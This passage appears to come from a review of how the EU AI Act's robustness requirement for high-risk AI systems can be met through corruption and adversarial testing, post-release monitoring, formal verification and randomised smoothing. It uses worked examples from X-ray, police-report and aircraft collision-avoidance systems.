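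Hornischer proves that in an important class of cases no useful program can be globally robust, even though global robustness sounds like the natural thing for a law to require. The proof assumes that *ε* is the same everywhere and that any realistic image can turn into any other through small, realistic steps.

1. Take one X-ray that the program labels "tuberculosis" and another that it labels "clear".
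2. Connect them with a chain of realistic images, each less than *ε* from the next.
3. Because the program is robust at the first image, it must also label the second one "tuberculosis".
4. The program must then be robust at the second image too, so the third gets the same label, and so on along the chain.
5. The last image must therefore get the label "tuberculosis", but the program labels it "clear".

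A program can be robust at every image only if it gives every image the same label. A useful program has to change its answer somewhere along the chain, and it can't be robust at the images on either side of that change.

The weakest assumption is that a chain of X-rays, each within *ε* of the next, connects healthy to diseased. If the two groups were separated by a gap wider than *ε*, a program could be robust throughout both. Such a gap seems unlikely for a disease that develops gradually, because some early cases will look almost healthy.

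Hornischer considers two weaker definitions. One lets *ε* vary, so that each image needs only some margin, however small. This is too easy to satisfy, because a typical neural network would count as robust in recognising a stop sign regardless of its training. The other, which Hornischer finds more promising, requires only that most nearby images, weighted by their similarity, get the same answer. A product specification could also keep a fixed margin and state what share of cases must have it, for example that 95% of test images keep their label under any change of up to two grey levels. The remaining 5% allows for borderline cases.

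### Article 15 in machine-learning terms

Nolte and colleagues translate Article 15 into research terms. Resistance to the accidents in paragraph 4 matches what researchers call natural or non-adversarial robustness, and resistance to the attacks in paragraph 5 matches adversarial robustness. In the X-ray example, the new scanner and the noise fall under Article 15's "robustness" requirement, and the manipulated pixels fall under its "cybersecurity" requirement.

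This division conflicts with an older EU law. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect systems and people from cyberthreats, which include any event that could disrupt a system, intentional or not. The AI Act treats a system certified under that law as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Nolte and colleagues argue that this reintroduces the broader definition. A provider whose certificate covers accidental failures could try to use it to show compliance with paragraph 4 as well. That argument looks weak, since the rule mentions only the cybersecurity requirements, but the AI Act does not rule it out.

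The standards committee has chosen the narrower meaning. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft cybersecurity standard from May 2026, defines cybersecurity for AI systems in terms of attempts by "malicious third parties" and covers adversarial examples and poisoned training data. It also states that such attacks can compromise a system's robustness, so the legal categories of robustness and cybersecurity differ more clearly in the causes they cover than in the effects.

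The translation is open to dispute on at least three grounds. One is Recital 27 in the Act's preamble, which places resistance to attempts to alter a system's use or performance under "technical robustness". Recitals aren't strictly binding, but the EU's Court of Justice gives them considerable weight. Nolte and colleagues explain this recital's wording as a remnant of the 2019 ethics guidelines and a 2020 Commission white paper, which both treated resistance to attack as part of robustness. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 proposal. Their explanation is convincing, because the binding text of paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, names adversarial examples.

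The legal terms also cover more than natural and adversarial robustness. Paragraph 4 includes faults inside the system, such as a failed server, which are unrelated to the distribution of the data. Paragraph 5 includes stolen information. A provider who tested only for natural and adversarial robustness would miss these parts of the two paragraphs. Nolte and colleagues accept that both legal terms can cover other things and offer their mapping only as a simple guide.

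The third ground is that some deliberate behaviour isn't an attack by an outsider. Suppose an applicant learns that a recruitment program favours certain phrases and fills a CV with them. The applicant means to influence the result, but paragraph 5 concerns "unauthorised third parties", and the employer invited the applicant to send a CV. Freiesleben and Grote class this kind of gaming as a change that the model itself causes, rather than as an adversarial attack. Paragraph 4 mentions problems that arise from a system's interaction with people, so it could cover gaming. A provider would be wise to test for gaming whichever paragraph applies.

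### Testing the model is not testing the system

Article 15 applies to AI systems, while most research on robustness tests models. The model is the trained component that turns an input into a prediction. The system may also include sensors, databases, a user interface, and software that prepares the input or processes the output.

Testing the model and testing the whole system can give opposite results. If the software that prepares X-rays crops images from a new scanner incorrectly, the system fails even though the model would have read a properly cropped image correctly. Conversely, the system could handle blurred images that the model misreads if a quality check catches them and sends them to a radiologist, a kind of backup plan that Article 15 allows.

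Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results. Paragraph 5 gives good support for separate assessment, because it lists training data, ready-made components, inputs and the model as separate targets for protection. Combining the results is harder. Suppose a system needs three components, each of which works correctly on 99% of images. The system works on 97% of images if the components fail on different ones, and on 99% if they always fail on the same ones. The provider can't tell from the separate results which figure is right, so it also needs to test the complete system.

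### Consistent performance over the lifecycle

Article 15's duty of consistent performance is hard to apply because, as Nolte and colleagues point out, the Act doesn't define "consistent" or "lifecycle". Elsewhere it uses "lifetime", which might mean the same thing or only the period of active use. "Lifecycle" could include design and development, but the Act mostly exempts testing and development before sale, except for testing in real-world conditions. One workable reading is that providers must plan for robustness during design, and the system must then be robust in use.

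For "consistent", Nolte and colleagues suggest looking at variance, a measure of how far results spread around their average. Low variance could count as consistency. On its own, however, this can favour the wrong system, as six months of results for two X-ray programs show:

| | Cases found each month (%) | Variance | Largest loss from a 90% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 88, 92, 88, 92, 88, 92 | 4.0 | 2 points |
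| Program B | 90, 89, 88, 87, 86, 85 | 2.9 | 5 points |

Program B has the lower variance, but it gets worse every month. A limit on how far performance may fall below the declared baseline would catch this. With a tolerance of three points, Program A passes every month and Program B fails in the fifth. Some variation is unavoidable because the patients differ each month, so the provider would also need enough cases to distinguish a real decline from chance.

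### When a system changes its own inputs

A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Article 15(4) expressly regulates such loops only in systems that continue to learn after sale. A recruitment program that retrains on its own shortlists can reinforce an early bias, partly because an employer sees how well people do the job only if it hires them. If the program wrongly rejects good applicants from one group, their later success elsewhere never enters the data, so the program has no evidence from which to correct the mistake when it retrains.

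A model that never changes can still be part of a feedback loop, because people respond to it. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a hospital that uses a COVID-19 model to help decide who gets treatment first. Some patients distrust algorithms and go elsewhere, so the model assesses a different population from the one it was trained on. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers may have to address this kind of loop under the general duty in paragraph 1, because such loops can reduce accuracy. This seems right, since a provider could otherwise avoid responsibility for feedback by freezing its model.

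It is less certain whether the rule in paragraph 4 covers periodic retraining. Nolte and colleagues read the rule as applying to online learning, in which a model updates continuously as data arrive. But the words "continue to learn" could reasonably also cover a recruitment program that a company retrains every three months on recent shortlists, because this creates much the same loop at a slower pace.

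Feedback also complicates the formula because the tester can no longer choose the perturbations independently of the system. Old CVs don't show how applicants will write once they know what the program selects for, so the provider has to simulate their response or compare incoming CVs with the original test set after launch. Retraining may restore performance for a while, but people can then respond to the new model. Freiesleben and Grote report that there are stable states in which a model performs well and its predictions cause no further shift, but only under very demanding conditions.

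## Measuring robustness by testing

Once a provider has stated its performance measure, operating domain, perturbations and tolerance, it can test its robustness claim by running the same cases through the system with and without each perturbation.

1. Choose a measure that reflects which errors matter most. Tamponi and colleagues compare a video filter for children, which should block anything harmful even if it also blocks some harmless videos, with a shoplifting detector, whose owner may accept false alarms in order to catch most thieves.
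2. Measure the baseline on cases that the finished system did not meet in training.
3. Make perturbed copies of the same cases, and check that the correct answers still apply. If a blur is so heavy that no radiologist could read the X-ray, a wrong answer reveals little about the program.
4. Run the system on the copies without changing anything else.
5. Report the baseline, the new result and the loss for each perturbation, and compare the loss with the tolerance.

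A robustness test covers only the cases and changes that testers try, whereas a mathematical proof can sometimes cover every change up to a certain size.

### How the measure changes the result

Suppose a program reads 1,000 chest X-rays, first as the hospital took them and then with a slight blur. It sends an image to a radiologist if its confidence score is too low. (The numbers are invented.)

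| Measure | Original images | Blurred images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 96% | 2 points lower |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 40 | Twice as many |
| Answers that differ from the original ones | – | 40 | 4% of patients |
| Images sent to a radiologist | 100 | 400 | Four times as many |

The program passes if the test allows accuracy to drop by three points. But it now makes twice as many mistakes, and the hospital has to find radiologists for another 300 images.

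The 40 changed answers are 30 that went from right to wrong and 10 that went from wrong to right. Nobody could work that out from the two accuracy figures. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* that separate, unmatched records for the original and perturbed images are often not enough to determine how many confident correct answers turned into confident mistakes. Storing the two results for each image together takes little effort, so a provider should do it.

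### Corruption tests

Most tests of natural robustness follow a design by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used software to damage photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression. Each kind of damage had five levels of severity. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, became the standard test for image classifiers.

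Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. For a corruption *c*, the corruption error is

*CE*(*c*) = [*E*(1, *c*) + … + *E*(5, *c*)] ÷ [*A*(1, *c*) + … + *A*(5, *c*)]

where *E*(*s*, *c*) is the percentage of images the model gets wrong at severity *s*, and *A*(*s*, *c*) is the same figure for AlexNet. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions. A score of 100% means the model did as badly as AlexNet, and lower is better.

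A model can get a good score simply by being more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts each model's error on undamaged images before dividing. These invented figures for one corruption show the difference:

| Errors (%) | Undamaged | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
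| Newer model | 24 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 250 |

The newer model's corruption error is 250 ÷ 350, or 71%, but its relative corruption error is (250 − 5 × 24) ÷ (350 − 5 × 44) = 130 ÷ 130, or 100%. Its accuracy drops exactly as much as AlexNet's at every severity, so its lower corruption error comes entirely from its better accuracy on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. ResNet-50, which is much more accurate than AlexNet, had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, but relative robustness hardly changed between the AlexNet and ResNet generations.

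The mean also gives all 15 corruptions equal weight. Ideally, each corruption's weight would match how often it occurs, but *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can be certain of these frequencies. A provider of X-ray software can at least leave out corruptions that don't occur in X-rays, such as snow, and should report the result for each remaining corruption separately.

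Corruption benchmarks also go out of date. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on ImageNet-C's corruptions because they wanted to test models on damage the models had never seen. But models now learn from billions of web images, many of them blurred or compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that good scores on ImageNet-C may show only that a model has seen such damage before. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 image models and 19 people on them. The best models matched or beat the best people.

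This is useful evidence about how models cope with novelty, but Li and colleagues chose their distortions because they hardly ever occur. A product test should measure performance under the conditions expected in use. If an X-ray program will receive blurred images in hospitals, its provider should train it and then test it on blurred images. It would also be sensible to hold back a few other perturbations from training to check how the program performs on unexpected inputs.

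### Whether artificial tests predict real changes

Blurring 10,000 images with software is much easier than collecting 10,000 new ones, so it matters whether good results on artificial damage carry over to real changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, using 204 models in 213 conditions. The conditions included seven natural shifts made from unmodified images, such as a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set and neighbouring frames from videos.

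They began with the problem that more accurate models tend to do better everywhere. One of their examples has a model that falls from 80% to 75% on a new test set and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the new set, but its loss is nearly three times as large. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues used 78 ordinary models to work out what score on the new set usually goes with a given score on the old one. A model's effective robustness is the difference between its actual score and that expected score:

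*ρ* = (accuracy on the new set) − *β*(accuracy on the old set)

where *β* is the curve fitted to the ordinary models. If models with 80% on the old set typically get 70% on the new one, and models with 90% typically get 80%, the two models in the example have effective robustness of +5 and −4 points. (The typical scores are invented.) A hospital choosing between the two for use under the new conditions might still prefer the second, because it makes slightly fewer mistakes there.

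Taori and colleagues then compared robustness to artificial changes with effective robustness on the new ImageNet test set. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, where 1 means a perfect correlation and 0 means none. Most robustness techniques gave little or no protection against the natural shifts. Training on far more data sometimes helped, but at best it reduced the drop in accuracy on the new test set from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

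A more recent paper, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), at first seems to contradict this. It tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, and compared their scores on artificially damaged images with their scores on real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog.

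| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues are too generous in concluding that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, though not for every condition. They compared raw scores without controlling for accuracy on ordinary images. A better model will usually score higher on both tests, which raises the correlation even if the artificial tests measure nothing specific to bad weather. Oddly, scores on artificial frost also tracked scores in real fog much better than scores on artificial fog did. The results support using corruption tests to rank models for this task, but not to estimate how much performance a carmaker's system will lose in real fog.

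Wei and colleagues found a more modest use for artificial damage in deciding what to test physically. They used photographs that other researchers had displayed on screens or printed, then rephotographed under many camera and lighting settings. For each of 44 models, they took the images the model originally classified correctly and made 18 artificially damaged copies of each. They then ranked the images by the average probability the model gave to the right answer on those copies.

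Under mild conditions, the 20% of images ranked riskiest contained 67% of the failures on screen photographs and 45% of those on prints. When images were ranked by the model's confidence on the undamaged image instead, the top 20% contained 58% and 36%. The advantage depended on matching each image with its own damaged copies. When the researchers swapped scores between images of the same class, the ranking was only slightly better than chance. Even with the original scores, the ranking was close to chance for prints under the most extreme conditions. A provider with a limited testing budget could use this method to choose which images to test physically, but it would still need the physical tests.

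Results for text are similar to those of the 2020 study. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked whether new question-answering datasets expose models that rely on known shortcuts. Some datasets exposed this reliance less well than an ordinary test, partly because the same shortcuts also worked on the new data. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) controlled for ordinary performance and found that better results on one shifted test set can accompany worse results on another. A good result on data from one new hospital is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well at another.

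### Spain's robustness guide

The most concrete official guidance so far is a robustness guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), which grew out of a pilot scheme with companies. It is not binding, and AESIA intends it as practical help until the European standards are ready. Its main example is a system that helps the police detect false crime reports. The system's worst error is to classify a true report as false, because the police may then fail to deal with it properly.

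In its risk analysis, the provider warns that particular words could change the classification. To test for this, the provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports. It then creates new versions of each by randomly changing 5% of the words, using a broad list of Spanish vocabulary, and compares the system's answers on the new and original versions. AESIA's description of the test doesn't include the number of reports, the number of versions per report or a pass mark.

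The test addresses a risk the provider has identified, is easy to repeat after every update, and could reveal a system that changes its answer because of one stray word. But a good result would support only a narrow claim, for several reasons.

Real reports differ in ways that random word changes don't reproduce. Two officers may summarise the same statement differently, or a tourist may describe a theft through an interpreter. Taori and colleagues mention earlier work on text which found that robustness to artificial word substitutions carried over only to a limited extent to natural ones.

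Some changes to the text alter its meaning. If the software replaces "stolen" with "lost", a different classification might be correct. The tester would have to read the versions, or restrict the changes to words that don't affect the facts, to know which different outputs are errors. The provider also needs to report accuracy, since a system can give the same wrong answer for every version.

Testing equal numbers of true and false reports makes it easier to examine each group, but the overall average can mislead. Suppose the changes switch the system's answer for 2% of true reports and 12% of false ones. In a balanced sample, the average is 7%, and most of the switches concern false reports. But if 95% of real reports are true, similar changes to 10,000 reports would switch the answer on 190 true ones and 60 false ones, so most of the people affected would be honest. The provider should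 therefore set a separate tolerance for true reports.

AESIA adds a second check, which it calls a formal method. The provider builds a function that classifies reports by how often certain words occur, and compares its classifications with the system's. Close agreement is odd evidence of robustness, because it could mean that the system also relies mostly on word counts, which is nearly the weakness that the first test is meant to detect.

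The general method in the guide has six steps: set the goals and metrics, plan the experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider returns to an earlier step, where it may improve the system, add metrics, rethink the experiments or correct the analysis, and repeats the process until it reaches the goal. This is normal during development, but it is risky as evidence of compliance because the provider can keep changing the test until the system passes. A provider can avoid this by setting the final metrics and tolerances before running a last test on data that it has not used before.

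An annex lists possible metrics, including the maximum error and balanced accuracy, which averages a system's success rates on positive and negative cases. AESIA warns that the area under the ROC curve, a popular measure, can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. Most of the metrics measure ordinary performance, so on their own they don't measure robustness. AESIA lets the provider choose the metrics but requires the documentation to state the minimum acceptable values.

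The guide is better on faults in the system around the model, which many academic benchmarks ignore. In its other example, a program scores employees for promotion using data from several sources, and some records may be incomplete. The system flags employees with less data than average so that staff can fill the gaps, and it can also produce an alternative ranking using estimates of the missing values. AESIA also wants providers to test on hardware that matches their customers', since a slow machine could delay an employee's score and harm their place in the ranking.

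### Searching for the worst case

Testing with random changes shows how a system performs on average, but an attacker needs only one change that works. A German specification, DIN (2020), therefore has separate clauses for evaluating robustness to corruption and to attack.

In an adversarial evaluation, software searches the allowed changes to each input for one that makes the model fail. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test cases that the model gets right and for which the search finds no such change. Every failure the search finds is real, but an unsuccessful search proves little, because a better one might succeed. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and a weak search finds changes that make it fail on 20 of those 90. Its measured robust accuracy is 70%. If a stronger search makes the same model fail on 60 of the 90, the figure drops to 30%, and the true figure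 could be lower still.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) shows the same effect in a single defended image classifier, whose accuracy ranges from 60.44% to 48.10% depending on the attack. A provider that ran only the mildest of these attacks could truthfully report the higher figure. Some defences also make the search for adversarial inputs harder without making the model more robust, so they look strong until someone uses a different search method.

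Published defences have often failed stronger tests. Researchers can recheck them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attack methods. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's creators re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found that the robustness of many had been overestimated by more than ten percentage points. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that robustness measured with AutoAttack was lower than originally published in almost all cases. Most of the researchers who published these defences were presumably trying to test them honestly and still overestimated them, which is a good reason to have someone other than the provider run this kind of evaluation.

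RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to every model. Its best-known category uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and lets the attack change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models in this category, the newest from 2024. In a copy of the table on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, apparently from early 2024, the leading model classified 93.27% of ordinary images correctly. Under attack, it scored 71.07% and the runner-up 70.69%. Later entries may have overtaken both.

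So the leading defence at that time still lost 22 points to changes that people would barely notice, even though the task had only ten possible answers. *VanillaBench* documents that robust models also remain less accurate than ordinary ones on images that nobody has attacked. A provider has to weigh this loss of accuracy, since it would affect honest users every day.

A model's rank on the leaderboard isn't evidence that a product using it is robust, because the ranking covers only one set of images and one limit on the size of the change. A real attacker may be able to alter a whole region of the image or upload a different file. The provider needs to work out what an attacker could do to its own system, then have evaluators with full knowledge of any defences search for successful attacks within those limits.

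### Monitoring after release

Even a good test covers only the conditions the provider expected when designing it. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle, so the provider also has to notice when those conditions change.

AESIA distinguishes two such changes. In data drift, the inputs change, as when the police start to receive reports about a new kind of online fraud. In model drift, the same input should now get a different answer. For example, if thieves adopt a trick that had previously appeared mainly in invented reports, the wording of the reports might stay the same, but more of them would be true.

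Data drift is fairly easy to detect, because software can compare the vocabulary, length and origin of new reports with those of the training data. But a change in the inputs may be harmless, and model drift can do a lot of harm while the inputs stay the same. The provider therefore needs to track accuracy itself, which requires knowing the right answers, and these may arrive months later or never.

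AESIA suggests estimating accuracy from the system's own confidence scores in the meantime. If the scores for 1,000 reports average 92%, and past scores were well calibrated (answers with a score of 92% were right 92% of the time), the provider can expect about 920 correct answers. This estimate can work under some kinds of data drift, but it fails under model drift because the system can keep giving scores of 92% while its real accuracy falls to 80%.

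*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting performance on changed data and found that they failed on datasets where groups of cases had strong spurious correlations, meaning patterns that go with the right answer but have nothing to do with it. The methods worked much better on groups without such correlations. The pneumonia model that relied on hooks at the edges of X-rays had learned this kind of pattern. A provider therefore can't count on these methods to detect a model with this flaw.

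No other method is a good substitute for checking some of the system's answers against the facts. In AESIA's example, police officers record the correct answer when the system makes an error, and the provider can use these corrections in later updates. But the officers will miss many of the worst errors, because if the system labels a true report as false and the police drop the case, nobody may ever find out. One remedy is to have officers fully investigate a random sample of reports, whatever the system's answer, and to calculate accuracy from that sample.

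AESIA also wants customers to have a display of the robustness metrics. If performance falls below the documented minimum, the system should alert a person and, if necessary, stop. The provider can release an update to a small group of users first, and must document new test results after each relevant change or retraining. The guide's advice on systems that continue to learn also covers systems that a provider retrains from time to time. This is broader than the reading of Article 15(4) that covers only continuous updates.

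### Which perturbations predict failures in the field

A provider can now choose from dozens of corruptions and several strong attack evaluations, but it has much less evidence about which of them would predict failures of its own product. Wei and colleagues come closest to providing that evidence. They compared artificial damage with real photographs of the same images, but used research models and a fixed set of pictures. None of the studies described here tracked a product in use to check whether its test results had predicted its failures.

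Part of the problem is how researchers choose perturbations. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually group image damage by benchmark design rather than by physical cause. Tamponi and colleagues want each field of use to have a list that links likely perturbations to their root causes and to ways of reducing them. Such lists would make it harder for a provider to leave out an awkward test, but somebody would still have to show that systems that pass the listed tests fail less often in practice.

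For X-ray software, researchers could run a fixed set of perturbation tests on several products before hospitals install them and publish the predicted losses in accuracy. Radiologists would then check a random sample of each product's results for a year. If ordinary accuracy scores predicted the failures just as well as the perturbation tests, the extra tests would add little. Manufacturers and hospitals would need to share records of their failures. Tamponi and colleagues propose a shared repository where providers could report what they have learned, but publishing may be riskiest for the companies with the most useful records.

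## Proving robustness mathematically

A mathematical proof can cover more variations of an input than anyone could test. Suppose an X-ray has 224 × 224 pixels and each may change by up to 2 grey levels in either direction. Each pixel then has five possible values, and the X-ray has 5 to the power of 50,176 possible versions, a number with more than 35,000 digits. A proof can rule out a failure in all of them. An adversarial search can go straight to the versions that seem most likely to cause a failure, but it can't rule out a failure among the rest.

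### Local robustness and the certified radius

Most proofs concern robustness at a single input. In symbols, a classifier *f* is locally robust at an input *x* with radius *ε* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*

where ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the distance between the two inputs. Researchers mostly use two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so the limit of 2 grey levels above is an ℓ∞ limit. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the same distance allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them.

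A certified radius is a distance from an input within which the model's output provably does not change. The true radius may be larger, because a method can fail to prove robustness that exists. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test inputs that the model gets right and for which a proof exists at the chosen radius. It is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under the worst permitted changes to those inputs, while the robust accuracy measured by an adversarial search is an upper bound.

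### How a network becomes a constraint problem

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a precise specification. Engineers applied it to ordinary software long before they applied it to neural networks.

Each unit in a network adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies a simple function to the total, most commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A verifier, the program that looks for a proof, writes these calculations as equations and the permitted inputs as inequalities. It then adds the opposite of the property to be proved. Any solution to the whole set is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds for every permitted input.

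Suppose a toy network has one input *x*, two hidden units *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*), and the output *y* = *a* + *b*. The property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1.

- An exact method considers each case. If *x* is positive, *b* is 0 and *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, *a* is 0 and *y* equals −*x*, also at most 1. The property therefore holds.
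- A bounding method works out a range for each unit. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't settle the question, because the method ignores the fact that *a* and *b* can't both be 1.

Bounding is fast and any property it proves is true, but it can miss properties that also hold. The best verifiers combine the two methods by computing bounds, splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose, and trying again on each part. Splitting the toy problem at *x* = 0 is enough to prove the property.

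Exact methods are slow because every ReLU can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that splits a ReLU into cases only when it has to. It also proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means that no known algorithm is guaranteed to be fast.

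The proof has two halves. The easy half is that anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. For the other half, Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a ReLU network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, and the question is whether some choice of true and false values makes at least one alternative true in every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

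*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃))

The result is 1 if any of the three alternatives is true and 0 otherwise. A final unit adds the results, so with 20 clauses it reaches 20 only if the choice satisfies all of them. Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and computer scientists have long considered 3-SAT hard.

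### Aircraft collision avoidance

The classic example in formal verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. In an early prototype, researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

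Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations leave gaps between the situations they try. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" always scores well enough if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice in similar conditions | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
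| The network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the other aircraft directly ahead | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| After "weak left", with a large vertical separation, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample in the one network checked |

The last counterexample confirmed a real disagreement between the network and the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. The 35 counterexamples to the second property turned out to be acceptable behaviour, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The property itself needed correcting, and no verifier can detect that a property has been specified wrongly.

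Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five inputs. At one, they found a counterexample within a distance of 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025, so the largest distance at which the network is robust lies between the two. At another, they proved robustness up to 0.1, which took about four hours.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Verifiers now compete every year on a shared set of problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 main sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams and 24 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up,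 Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108.

These are some of the winner's results:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
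| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, although some originally took days. The winner and three other tools also solved all 100 problems in a set made from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, so NP-completeness doesn't make every moderately sized problem hard in practice.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every property it was given for VGG16, the largest network, partly because some of those problems let only a few pixels change. It failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers less than a thousandth of that size. Transformers contain functions more complicated than ReLUs, and the α,β-CROWN team, which designed these problems, had removed the easiest cases.

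Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result deserves some suspicion, because ACT gave ten wrong answers or invalid counterexamples elsewhere in the competition. The designers of the transformer problems had also removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so a false "proved" would be hard to catch. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample in the competition, including the winner, which gave one.

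Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a claimed proof depends on the verifier being correct. Rounding is another difficulty because many verifiers model exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a provider that relies on a proof would be wise to confirm it with a second verifier.

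### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks for

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), better known by its number, 24029-2, is a 23-page international standard on using formal methods to assess neural networks. The developer models the network, states the requirement mathematically, and applies a method that ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The standard covers four properties:

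- stability: whether the output stays the same when the inputs vary over a stated domain
- sensitivity: how far the output varies when the inputs change
- relevance: how much each input affects the output
- reachability: whether a system that acts step by step can reach a given state, such as a goal or a failure

AESIA explains the same four properties to providers under the AI Act. It illustrates sensitivity with an insulin pump, whose doses must stay within the manufacturer's limits.

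Under the 2022 draft of the ISO/IEC standard, a developer who wants to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs "shall" express a stability property. This can be a yes-or-no question about whether the variation is below a threshold, or an open question about the largest region in which the output is stable. The developer has to supply the threshold and the region, so the standard covers how to organise a proof, but the developer decides how large a radius is enough. Following the standard gives no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited it under the AI Act.

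### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works even for very large networks because, unlike formal verification, it doesn't have to follow the calculations inside them. It turns any existing classifier (the base classifier) into a "smoothed" classifier, which gives the answer that the base classifier would give most often for copies of the image with random noise added. Earlier papers had proved robustness guarantees for this method, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible one for normally distributed noise.

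1. Choose the noise level *σ* (sigma), the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel.
2. Run the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies of the image and note the most common answer.
3. Run it on a much larger, fresh batch and count how often it gives that answer. Reusing the first batch would bias the count upwards.
4. Use the count to calculate *p*, a lower bound on the true probability of that answer, at a chosen level of confidence.
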